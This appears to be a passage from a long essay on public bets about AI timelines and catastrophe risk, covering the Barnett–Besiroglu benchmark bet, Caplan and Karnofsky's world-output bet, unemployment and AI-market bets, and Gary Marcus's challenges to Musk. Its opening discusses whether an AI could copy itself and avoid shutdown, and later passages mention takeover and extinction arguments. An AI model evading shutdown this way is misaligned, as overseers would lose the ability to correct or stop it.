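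The best crux for bringing a skeptic and a concerned person closer together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. In a typical pair, with one person from each group, estimates of the probability of catastrophe were 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer would, on average, reduce that difference to about 21.5 points, a drop of roughly 5 percent.

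People often argue about AI's near-term economic effects and its progress in many abilities, but these turned out to be weak cruxes. That limits what anyone could learn about the risk of extinction from an AI winning an Olympiad medal, or from the benchmark bets that skeptics offered in 2022 to people with short timelines.

Eight weeks of discussion changed the two groups' estimates little. The concerned group's median fell from 25 percent to 20, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

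Much of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. Both groups thought there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances of AI doing severe harm within the next thousand years, 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics.

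The study was small and deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly. Its measure of a crux also depends on people correctly predicting how their views would change. But these participants had given numbers and spent weeks looking for a question that would bring them closer together, so it is believable when a pessimist says that no bet ending by 2030 would settle the argument about extinction.

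That is a weaker claim than saying there is nothing to bet on. A pessimist and a skeptic may disagree widely about how likely METR is to find an AI that can avoid being shut down, even if the answer would hardly affect what either expects by 2100. Both could then expect to profit from a bet on METR's findings. If the pessimist declines because the bet wouldn't settle whether AI will cause extinction, she has given a good reason not to treat it as a test of her views on extinction, but she hasn't explained why she would turn down the money.

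## Barnett and Besiroglu's offer on AI benchmarks

Barnett and Besiroglu, two members of LessWrong, offered to bet on AI's near-term progress a year before Rosenberg and colleagues found that such progress was a weak crux. They were answering a 2022 post, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*. After reading a week's worth of new papers, including one on Google's language model PaLM, its author thought there was a more than 30 percent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The author wanted the leaders of the effective altruism movement to switch to urgent advocacy among AI researchers.

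On April 9, 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu called this claim "strongly overstated" in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by a set date. Anyone who disagreed could choose even odds for January 1, 2026, or 3-to-1 odds in Barnett and Besiroglu's favor for January 1, 2030. The next day, the original poster withdrew the call for an alarm and apologized for it, but stood by the probability.

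These were the milestones:

- An AI scores above 80 percent in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects.
- A developer trains a single model using more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or using computing that would cost $1 billion to buy from cloud providers.
- An AI scores above 90 percent on MATH, a collection of competition problems, without using a calculator or running code.
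- An AI's first attempts pass every test on more than 80 percent of the competition-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises.
- An AI wins a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, under the conditions Christiano had written for his bet with Yudkowsky.
- A robot loads and unloads an ordinary dishwasher and puts the dishes away, with an error rate below 1 percent and at close to human speed.
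- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, counting mistakes that a human driver stepped in to prevent.

Forecasters call turning a vague disagreement into a question with resolution criteria "operationalization". The original post, *It's time for EA leadership*, badly needed this. One reader complained that the post named no events that could prove the author wrong, so the author could claim to have been basically right whatever happened.

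### Why a believer could decline

The 2026 bet had a break-even probability of 50 percent. In the 2030 bet, the other person risked $3 for every $1 they could win, so they needed to be more than 75 percent sure that at least two milestones would occur. Readers soon pointed out that the original post had given a probability of only about 30 percent, and for a different event. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so a believer should think them much more likely than 30 percent.

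That is true, but 75 percent is a long way up. Suppose the author gives the dangerous scenario a 30 percent chance and is certain that at least two milestones would occur in it by 2030. If y is the chance of two milestones in all other scenarios, the author should accept only if

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × y > 0.75,

which requires y to be above 64 percent. The same calculation for the 2026 bet requires only 29 percent. But January 2026 comes early in the author's window of three to seven years, so certainty about the dangerous scenario would be much harder to justify.

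The author thought only the MMLU and APPS milestones were likely to be reached in the scenario they had in mind. Two milestones were enough to win, but that left no margin for error. Barnett was baffled that anyone could expect AGI soon without good self-driving cars or dishwashing robots. The author replied that a system might be extremely good at software engineering while understanding the physical world little better than AI did in 2022.

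Barnett's own estimate makes the offer look even less like a test of sincerity. He wrote that he expected to lose the 2030 bet "with >50% probability" and took it because the odds favored him. If he gave himself a 40 percent chance of winning, he could expect to gain $300 by risking $500 to win $1,500. A believer who also thought that two milestones were 60 percent likely should have turned him down. An onlooker might have taken that refusal as proof that the believer was bluffing, even though he and Barnett would have agreed about the milestones.

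### Money tied up until 2030

A reader also complained that the 2030 bet would lock up a believer's money for eight years "for a measly 33% return". Someone who set aside $1,500 in April 2022 and won would have $2,000 about 7.7 years later. That is an annual return of

(2000/1500)^(1/7.7) − 1 ≈ 3.8 percent,

even for a person who was certain to win. At the 5 percent that Grilo expected from global stocks, $1,500 would have grown to about $2,180, so the certain winner would have done better not to bet.

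More generally, if the bettor could earn a return r over t years, setting aside L dollars to win W raises the break-even probability from L/(L + W) to

L(1 + r)^t/(L + W).

At a 2 percent annual return, the 2030 bet's break-even probability rises from 75 percent to about 87 percent. At 5 percent, it exceeds 100 percent, so nobody should accept the bet. The 2026 bet is less affected because the wait is shorter and the winner doubles their stake. Even at a 5 percent return, its break-even probability rises only from 50 percent to about 60 percent.

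Jeff Kaufman made a similar calculation in *Long Bets by Confidence Level* for Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation where winnings go to charity. After allowing for the site's fees, he found that someone 60 percent sure of winning would do better to invest the money for charity if the bet lasted more than six years. For someone 90 percent sure, the limit was 32 years. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the essayist Gwern compared the site's bets with a stock index and concluded that the site was a poor way even to raise money for charity.

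Barnett and Besiroglu didn't ask for a deposit, however. A believer could have avoided the lock-up cost by leaving the $1,500 in stocks and selling shares only if they lost. That cost is a good reason to decline when an escrow agent holds the stakes, or when the bettor has no other savings and must keep the cash ready. For most people with money invested, the 75 percent threshold was the better reason.

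### Repeated two-year contracts

The offer included a way to settle the bet early. Besiroglu had described it two weeks earlier in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), using five-year periods, which he and Barnett shortened to two years. At the end of each period, both bettors privately report their current credence to a trusted intermediary, who announces the two figures at the same time. Either bettor can then end the bet, and the payment depends on how far the average of the two figures has moved from the original odds.

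Suppose a believer and Besiroglu each stake $500 at even odds on whether two milestones will occur. Two years later, the believer puts the probability at 80 percent and Besiroglu puts it at 60. The average is 70, 20 points above the original 50, so Besiroglu pays 20 percent of the $1,000 pot, or $200. The believer gets this money years before the deadline, when it is more likely to be useful to someone who expects AGI soon.

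The believer could gain by exaggerating. Reporting 100 percent would raise the average to 80 and the payment to $300. Besiroglu's answer was to make each person accept further bets, on either side, at the odds they had reported. A believer who claimed 100 percent could then have to put up all of a new $1,000 pot for a bet they privately valued at $800. They would lose $200 on average, twice what they gained by exaggerating. A new pot of $500 would only cancel the gain, so in this simple version the further bets need to be more than half the size of the original. Besiroglu said only that they should be a non-trivial fraction of it.

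Honest reports can still produce a misleading payment. A commenter called MichaelStJules pointed out that one bettor may have started with much more favorable odds than the other. If the believer put the chance at 90 percent and Besiroglu put it at 45, their average would be 67.5 percent, and Besiroglu would owe $175 after two years even if nothing had happened and neither had changed his mind. The contract gives people a reason to bet, but its early payments are weak evidence of who is right.

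Another commenter, Dagon, saw no reason to expect the other bettor's opinion to become more accurate over time on a question nobody could test. He thought people should look for shorter-term events that their theories lead them to predict differently. Such events provide better evidence when they exist, but they can be hard to find, as Christiano and Yudkowsky's months of searching show.

### Two takers and two early concessions

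Two people accepted the offer. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, risking $500 against $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 against $500. A reader suggested that Helm-Burger ask for payment in advance, as Yudkowsky had, but Helm-Burger replied that he mainly wanted to convince people that he took his beliefs seriously. He also said he was betting on "frightening progress" by 2030 rather than on a takeover, so he could expect to be around to collect.

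Less than three months after the offer, Google announced Minerva, a language model that scored more than 50 percent on MATH. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult, and on a previous record of 6.9 percent. When he downloaded the problems, he found that many needed little more than putting numbers into a formula. The old record also came from a version of GPT-2, a much weaker model than the best of 2022. He lowered his chance of winning to 50 percent for the 2026 bet and 25 percent for the 2030 bet, which gave both bets an expected value of exactly zero for him.

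In a later comment on the post, Barnett found fault with every milestone except the dishwashing robot. Random guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU, and the trend suggested that models would score above 90 percent within a few years. The computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, and another three and a half years at that rate would multiply it by 128. AI-written programs could pass all of APPS's tests without being correct. He suspected that Christiano had exaggerated the difficulty of an Olympiad gold medal, and realized that most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives.

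Some of his criticisms were a little harsh. A reader objected that untrained people averaged only about 35 percent on MMLU and that GPT-3 had scored about 45, so 80 was a respectable target. But using seven milestones also made the bet riskier than any one of them suggested. If each had a 25 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least two would be

1 − 0.75^7 − 7 × 0.25 × 0.75^6 ≈ 56 percent.

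Progress in one area of AI usually comes with progress in others, which changes the figure. If the seven milestones always succeeded or failed together, the figure would be 25 percent. Someone who judged each milestone unlikely could therefore take either side of an even bet, depending on how closely they thought the milestones were linked.

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which averaged about 86 percent on MMLU. Barnett doubted that it had passed 80 percent in every subject. When a reader argued that a planned £900 million British supercomputer might meet the billion-dollar condition, Barnett replied that the condition concerned the cost of one training run, not of the machine. He said he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early. On March 16 he conceded, although he didn't think he had lost yet, and left Besiroglu free to continue. Besiroglu conceded on December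 23, and both men paid.

They were probably right about where the bet was heading. In early 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8 percent chance of winning on the original 2026 terms, though only 17 people had traded. The Olympiad medals that summer met one of the two milestones needed.

### Why so few people accepted

Looking back, Barnett was surprised that more people hadn't wanted to bet, because anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen that his predictions were poor. A reader agreed, pointing out that dozens or perhaps hundreds of LessWrong members with short timelines had seen terms that favored them. The reader wondered whether so few people wanting to bet was evidence about "actual beliefs vs talked about beliefs". Barnett thought it more likely that few people had realized how weak the benchmarks were, since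 he hadn't realized it himself.

The number of takers is weaker evidence than either of them allowed. The offer was capped at $1,000, and two $500 bets reached the cap, so we can't tell how many more people might have accepted. One other reader asked whether he was too late. Another said he would take the 2030 bet if a deliberate slowdown by AI companies would cancel it, and he believed for nearly a year that he had a bet. One commenter offered anyone the same bet at better odds and in almost any amount. Nobody seems to have accepted publicly, which is slightly better evidence of reluctance.

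Barnett's explanation also fits well-informed readers' judgments of the milestones. One reader who worked with robots predicted that none would occur by 2026 and only the billion-dollar training run by 2030. When someone offered him the favorable side of the 3-to-1 bet, he said he wasn't interested in betting money, even though he would have won by his own forecast. Nobody took this to mean that he secretly had short timelines. Someone who does expect short timelines could also decline simply because they don't want to bet money.

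Barnett himself turned down a second bet. A reader who was confident of winning the first bet offered to replace MATH with a harder test and bet again at the same odds. Barnett said he had been too careless the first time and didn't want to do the research to find a good replacement. That is a reasonable excuse, and people who never answered his original offer could have given the same one. Checking seven milestones properly takes hours, and a believer who was 90 percent sure of winning the 2030 bet could expect to gain only $300.

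Some of the people who didn't respond may still have talked about short timelines more confidently than they believed in them, and nothing in the thread rules this out. But the offer wasn't addressed to anyone in particular, so a person who scrolled past it hasn't refused a bet. A challenger who wants to test someone's sincerity has to ask that person directly.

### Losing the bet and keeping the view

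Barnett had never thought the milestones would mean AGI was close. He and Besiroglu chose benchmarks because they wanted terms that would suit both people who expected a sudden takeoff and those who expected a gradual one. In Barnett's view, AI had been passing benchmarks since 2012, and each time researchers had invented a harder one. He saw a huge gap between doing well on tests and transforming the economy.

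If he was right, a win for Barnett and Besiroglu would count much more against the post they were answering than a loss would count in its favor. Suppose a reader gives the post's short timelines a 30 percent chance. She thinks two milestones are 95 percent likely to be reached by 2026 if timelines are short, and 60 percent likely if they aren't. If two milestones are reached and Barnett and Besiroglu lose, her credence in short timelines should rise from 30 percent to about 40. If they win, it should fall to about 5.

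Several readers drew much broader conclusions from the loss. One urged Barnett, after he conceded, to accept that AI would reach dangerous capabilities between 2025 and 2029. Another wrote three years after the original post that it had been right and that "People who disagreed with this post lost their bets." But the post's window runs until April 2029, and the bet was about tests that an AI could pass without being dangerous. Someone who later reviewed the list noticed that AI had met all the test conditions but not the ones for the robot and the self-driving car.

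Barnett did change his mind, though he gave mostly other reasons. In *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), he wrote that using ChatGPT had persuaded him that long chains of reasoning were not a strong barrier for language models. He had also built a forecasting model with a median of 2037, and he now expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years rather than 20. He still thought benchmarks run far ahead of economic change, but his median date for transformative AI, which he defined as world economic growth above 30 percent in a year or something comparably significant, became 2047. He later said his previous median had been about 2070.

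Minerva's success on MATH had moved Barnett's median by only "a few years". He concluded that the test was easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. A reader disagreed, arguing that if existing models had been far more capable than anyone realized, Barnett should expect AGI sooner. Barnett had looked at the problems, so he had good evidence for his explanation. But almost any benchmark looks easier once a machine has passed it, and a forecaster who always blames the test won't learn from losing. Christiano avoided this problem by writing down, before he knew who had won, how his views would change. Barnett and Besiroglu published detailed resolution criteria for every milestone, but they didn't say what they would conclude if they lost.

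### Must a bet come with an argument?

Several critics called the offer misleading because it gave no reasons for expecting longer timelines. One said that people with long timelines could use such offers to appear calm and virtuous, while those sounding the alarm looked desperate. Barnett protested that he and Besiroglu had intended "a bet, and only a bet". He argued that requiring everyone who offered a bet to write out their case would add hours of work and discourage people from offering bets.

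This seems right as a general rule. Someone who offers a bet is inviting others to disagree for money, and the person who accepts doesn't need to know the other side's reasons. But Barnett and Besiroglu had introduced their bet as a reply to a specific post, saying that it would "substantiate" their disagreement, and a reader could fairly ask how a bet that Barnett expected to lose did that. At a moderator's suggestion, they changed the title to a plain description of the offer. That satisfied one of the critics, provided that nobody treated an offer to bet as stronger evidence than it was.

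Writing out the argument might also have saved them money. Barnett would have needed to describe the MATH problems to explain why a score of 90 percent was far away. When he did open the file, he changed his mind about the problems within two days.

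## Caplan and Karnofsky's bet on the size of the world economy

An AI could pass most of Barnett and Besiroglu's tests without changing much outside a laboratory. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to bet on whether AI would change the world as a whole. He suspected it would transform the economy but couldn't decide whether the result would be wonderful or terrible. Bryan Caplan expected AI to be like electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

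Caplan published the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* after about a month of negotiation. The bet is on real gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if output in at least one year by the end of 2044 was plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with consumer prices, and the loser must pay and concede publicly within three months of a clear result.

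### What Karnofsky needed to believe

Karnofsky risks $1,000 to win $5,000, so his break-even probability is 1,000/6,000, or about 17 percent. Neither man has to set money aside, so there is no lock-up cost.

For output to quadruple in twenty years, it must grow by

4^(1/20) − 1 ≈ 7.2 percent a year.

At 3 percent annual growth, the world economy would reach only 1.8 times its 2024 level in twenty years. If AI makes little difference at first, growth must be faster later for Karnofsky to win. After ten years at 3 percent, output would have to grow by about 11.5 percent a year for the next ten. After fifteen years at 3 percent, it would have to grow by about 21 percent a year for the last five. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period in history.

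Because the bet covers both boom and collapse, his accepting it doesn't show which of them he expects. It can also pay him while he is alive to use the money, though perhaps not when he needs it. If he could win only through a boom that halved the value of a dollar to him, his break-even probability would rise to about 29 percent.

A collapse could also leave the winner unpaid. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is settled, nobody pays, although a backup judge still names a winner. Suppose Karnofsky gave a boom and a collapse a 10 percent chance each. He would expect to gain $200 without this clause, but to lose $50 with it if half of the possible collapses would kill him or Caplan.

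### Caplan as judge

Official statistics might miss much of what an advanced AI produced. Karnofsky's example was AI systems that make huge amounts of things for their own purposes, without enriching or attacking humans. Caplan promised to count such output even if no government did. Valuing it will be hard, because economists usually value goods at market prices, and goods that nobody buys or sells have no market price.

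Caplan therefore has to use his judgment, and he noted that the terms make him the judge in his own case. If Karnofsky thought there was only an 80 percent chance that Caplan would concede a genuine loss, Karnofsky's break-even probability would rise from 17 percent to about 21 percent. The word "plausible" helps Karnofsky, since he doesn't need to prove that output quadrupled. Caplan has a reputation for fairness to protect, but also a long winning record. He once bet that no major country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won because Britain left 30 days too late.

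A larger bet from August 2026 relies on official data instead. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, by the end of 2033. The bet breaks even for them if the probability of that is 20 percent. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis supplies the figures, and a neutral arbiter will settle any dispute. These terms leave much less room for a biased ruling, but output that the Bureau didn't count, such as that of factories in space, wouldn't help MacAskill's side.

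Alex Tabarrok, who is first in line to replace Caplan as judge of the Karnofsky bet, is also a skeptic, at least about explosive growth by 2033. He wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he would side with Moll, but that he didn't think either side was bullshitting.

### A boom is not a catastrophe

Someone can expect AI to produce enormous economic growth without expecting it to kill anyone. Matthew Barnett, who once bet against rapid progress on benchmarks, has since bet Ted Sanders that world output or energy use will exceed its previous peak by 30 percent in some year before 2043. Caplan said in *Explosive Growth Bet*, on Bet On It, that he was ready to make a similar bet against Barnett. Yet Barnett puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century below 20 percent and often argues with pessimists.

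Karnofsky could also win his bet with Caplan because of an event that AI didn't cause, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic that halved world output. One of Caplan's readers gave Karnofsky about a 10 percent chance of winning and attributed much of that chance to war.

A pessimist can also deny that the economy will change much before it is too late to prevent disaster. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that this point of no return could easily come years before growth speeds up. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction but would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. New products and factories also take years to build. He points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He doesn't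 claim this order of events is certain, only that growth is a poor guide to when the danger will come.

Suppose a pessimist agrees with Kokotajlo and gives a 60 percent chance that AI kills everyone by 2044 without a boom first. She gives 5 percent to a boom or a collapse that both bettors survive, and 35 percent to neither. Nobody pays after extinction, so on Karnofsky's side she would expect

0.05 × 5,000 − 0.35 × 1,000 = −100 dollars.

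She should decline, and would do better on Caplan's side, so refusing Karnofsky's terms is no evidence against her 60 percent estimate. Refusing them would count against someone who, like Christiano, had predicted a boom before the danger.

### Unemployment in 2027

In May 2025, Vasco Grilo and the superforecaster David Manheim agreed to bet on a proxy that resolves sooner, the unemployment rate in the United States. Under the terms given in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (Grilo, 2025), Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if the monthly rate averages more than 8 percent in 2027. Otherwise Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. Manheim breaks even if the probability of unemployment averaging above 8 percent is one in three.

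Manheim bet partly because of AI, but also because he expected bad economic policy under Trump and a growing risk of recession. He called the odds close to fair and said he mostly wanted his unusually pessimistic views on record. He also described the bet as a hedge, since money would be worth more to him if he was right. A commenter, Dan Keys, objected that onlookers learn most from a bet when both people expect a large profit, and that people eager to bet may accept terms that are roughly neutral for them.

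A pessimist could reject the assumption that dangerous AI will first put millions of people out of work. Thomas Kwa, another commenter, thought robots wouldn't be ready by 2027 and that AI companies could afford to keep employees they no longer needed. Manheim would lose even if unemployment stayed at 4 percent until June and then jumped to 11, because the average for the year would be 7.5 percent. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe in the 2030s can decline this bet without being inconsistent.

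Kwa had said that 2029 might be different, so Grilo offered him $10,000 against $5,000 on that year's unemployment. Kwa declined because he had no strong view on unemployment or short timelines, but he listed other predictions he might bet on. One was that world energy use had a better than 25 percent chance of rising by 25 percent in a single year before 2035. Grilo suggested $12,000 against $4,000, which breaks even at exactly 25 percent. Kwa thought he would profit but declined, saying financial markets probably offered better odds. Onlookers still learned more from this refusal than from most, because Kwa had stated probabilities before he saw the terms.

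### A crash in the AI market

Grilo and Manheim began their negotiation under the announcement of another bet. Remmelt Ellen and Marcus Abramovitch, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. Ellen, who wants communities to organize against AI companies, wins if at least two of these conditions hold:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
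- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's revenue from data centers falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter before the deadline.

Ellen needed about a 17 percent chance of winning to break even. He had already lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to roughly a quarter, while Abramovitch put it at 4 percent. Ellen later lowered his estimate again, to one in eight, which turned an expected gain of $2,500 into an expected loss of $1,250, but he stood by the bet.

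The companies' revenues are now far above the thresholds. Anthropic took in $386 million in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), so Ellen needed its revenue to fall back to about that level. Instead, it took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $20 billion at the end of 2025 and $40 billion by August 2026. Even at the lower rate, OpenAI would earn $1.6 billion in less than a month. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's data center business brought in $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Ellen can no longer meet two of the conditions, and Abramovitch has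 asked him to pay.

The bet was on revenue, which never matched Ellen's argument very well. He thought investors would tire of companies that lose billions of dollars a year, but that customters might keep paying for subscriptions. He had proposed measuring investment, but Abramovitch didn't want interest rates, tariffs or one large funding round to decide the bet, and Ellen accepted revenue partly because he was asking for long odds. Anthropic's operating loss shrank from $8.1 billion in 2025 to $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026, which is better evidence against his argument than its sales are. But Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the company has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, and Ellen had expected a crash by 2029, not necessarily by 2026.

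This bet is a misleading test of belief in catastrophe. A crash would leave companies with less money to build dangerous systems, so a pessimist with short timelines should expect no crash and would have had good reason to take Abramovitch's side. A pessimist can also decline the bet because they think strong sales are little evidence of whether an AI will turn on people.

### Betting on protective policies

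A crash bet does have one advantage for a pessimist, since it pays out when she is more likely to live to spend the money. A 2026 proposal deliberately uses the same idea by having pessimists bet that governments will adopt policies that would make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on new data centers, a federal AI safety law or an agreement between the United States and China.

Suppose a ticket costs $10 and pays $100 if a moratorium passes by 2030. A pessimist thinks she has an 80 percent chance of a normal life afterwards with a moratorium and 40 percent without one, so money is worth twice as much to her if it passes. If m is her probability that it passes, she breaks even when

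m × 0.8 × 90 = (1 − m) × 0.4 × 10,

which gives m ≈ 5 percent. She can buy the ticket even though she thinks its price is too high for anyone who doesn't share her fears. The person who sells it to her doesn't need any opinion about AI risk, only about politics.

However, onlookers can't tell from her purchase whether she fears AI or simply expects Congress to act. One commenter pointed out that many such purchases would make the market price a worse forecast of the policy. Another noted that her $100 rewards opponents for blocking the moratorium and ties up money she could have spent campaigning for it.

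The value of money may not depend so simply on the policy either. A pessimist who mainly wants money to reduce the danger may find it most useful when a weak policy passes or a good one narrowly fails, and of little use when humanity is already safe or already lost. She may also think that a moratorium would only move data centers abroad. And if she thinks AI will probably kill everyone *because* governments won't act, she might give the moratorium a 1 percent chance and refuse the $10 ticket for that reason.

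### When a pessimist rejects every proxy

Each of these refusals is reasonable alone, but a skeptic may wonder what would ever count against the pessimist's view. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this criticism of Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who together wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they ask only for testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence, and they call a theory without any "functionally unfalsifiable". They also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have declared their theory compatible with whatever AI has done so far.

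Yudkowsky answered that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. A chess player can be sure that a strong program will beat him without knowing any of its moves. Barnett replied that nobody has given a comparably strong reason to expect a particular outcome from AGI. Another participant in that argument compared the pessimist to an astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth. The astronomer may not know the asteroid's color, but should be able to say where it will appear in the sky before it arrives. By this standard, a pessimist can refuse proxies that skeptics choose but should be able to propose one of her own.

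She may not be able to, even if she is right. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) set out conditions that a formal model must meet before it can help evaluate arguments that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true. Their results raise the possibility that current scientific methods can't detect what would cause the danger, whether or not it is real. A view can be hard to test and still be true, and the claim that AI *won't* cause extinction is just as hard to test. This difficulty makes great confidence harder to justify on either side.

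The excuse is much weaker for a pessimist who says that recent events have made her more worried. Suppose she gave doom a 30 percent chance and then saw a development that she had thought 70 percent likely if humanity was doomed and 30 percent likely if it wasn't. Her credence in doom should rise to 50 percent. If the development had not happened, her credence should have fallen to about 16 percent. Before the event, she would have given the development a 42 percent chance overall. A skeptic who put doom at 1 percent but otherwise agreed with her would have given it about 30 percent. She could have bought a ticket from him for $36 that paid $100 if the development happened, and both could have expected to profit. If she expects future developments to worry her in the same way, she can name one now and offer the skeptic a price.

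## Gary Marcus's public challenges to Musk and Brundage

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and author, has argued for years that AI is much less reliable than its promoters claim. Betting is easier for him than for most pessimists about AI risk, because if he is right, he will still be able to use his winnings. Since 2022 he has repeatedly challenged Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, to bet on how soon AI will match or surpass people, and Musk doesn't seem to have answered. In December 2024, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, accepted a bet with Marcus on a similar question.

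### The offers to Musk

At the end of May 2022, Musk told Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely exist by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, describe how Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the sum and other people raised the pool to $500,000. Marcus had drawn up five tests with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and an AI would have to pass at least three:

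- Watch a film and explain accurately what happens, who the characters are and what they want.
- Do the same for a novel, going beyond the literal text.
- Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
- Convert mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Musk did not respond. Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that he should take the bet if he believed his forecast, and otherwise admit that his pronouncements were "off-the-cuff hunches."

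Fear of losing is a poor explanation for Musk's silence, because many forecasters thought he would win. Within two weeks of the challenge, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) reported that forecasters on Metaculus probably favored Musk's side, "except that he has yet to agree to it." By January 2025, a forecast listed beside Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave a 96 percent chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030.

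The second challenge was much worse for Musk. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human "probably around the end of next year." Marcus offered him $1 million, and investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus's open letter to Musk, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, didn't say how the winner would be decided.

A few days later, in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus wrote that he took Musk's claim to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. Marcus could therefore win by finding a single task that the best people could do and AI couldn't, and he thought there might be millions of such tasks. "If I were Elon, I wouldn’t take the bet either," he wrote. A reader of his newsletter objected that Marcus was reading the prediction in its strongest possible form, and that a weaker version might be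 defensible.

Marcus's admission makes the 2024 offer a poor test of sincerity. If Musk had publicly declined, listeners would have learned only that he didn't hold the most extreme version of his claim. One of Marcus's readers opened a prediction market on whether Musk would accept, and 93 percent of participants, including Marcus, thought he wouldn't. The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the bet and got no reply.

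Musk has no general rule against betting. According to Fortune (2025), the writer Sam Harris says he bet Musk on whether Covid-19 cases would pass 35,000. When the United States had reported 35,000 *deaths*, Harris texted Musk to ask whether that settled the bet, and Musk didn't answer. This is only Harris's account, but if it is accurate, Musk's acceptance of a bet wouldn't have been a very good guide to his beliefs either.

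### How the 2025 date passed

Most observers would say that Musk's prediction failed. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded it "mostly false", while noting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. During 2025, Musk moved the date, saying that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure." At Davos in January 2026, he gave the end of 2026 as the date, according to Mint's *Quote of the Day* (2026). On August 31, 2026, he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

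Marcus offered Musk another million dollars. Two days after Musk's new forecast, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that Musk had responded to neither offer.

On November 22, Musk announced that superintelligence had already arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) explains that two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is a famous problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 19th century. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there is still no car that can drive itself in all conditions.

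If Musk had accepted the 2026 offer, he and Marcus might already be arguing about who had won, and a million-dollar bet on the wording of Musk's post could easily have led to a lawsuit. LeCun's example wouldn't have helped Marcus, because Musk's August forecast excluded anything that involved moving physical objects. A proof of one theorem, however important, doesn't show that AI can do *everything* digital.

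### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Brundage had left OpenAI two months before he bet, after six years there. Under the terms in Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. They chose tasks of varying difficulty:

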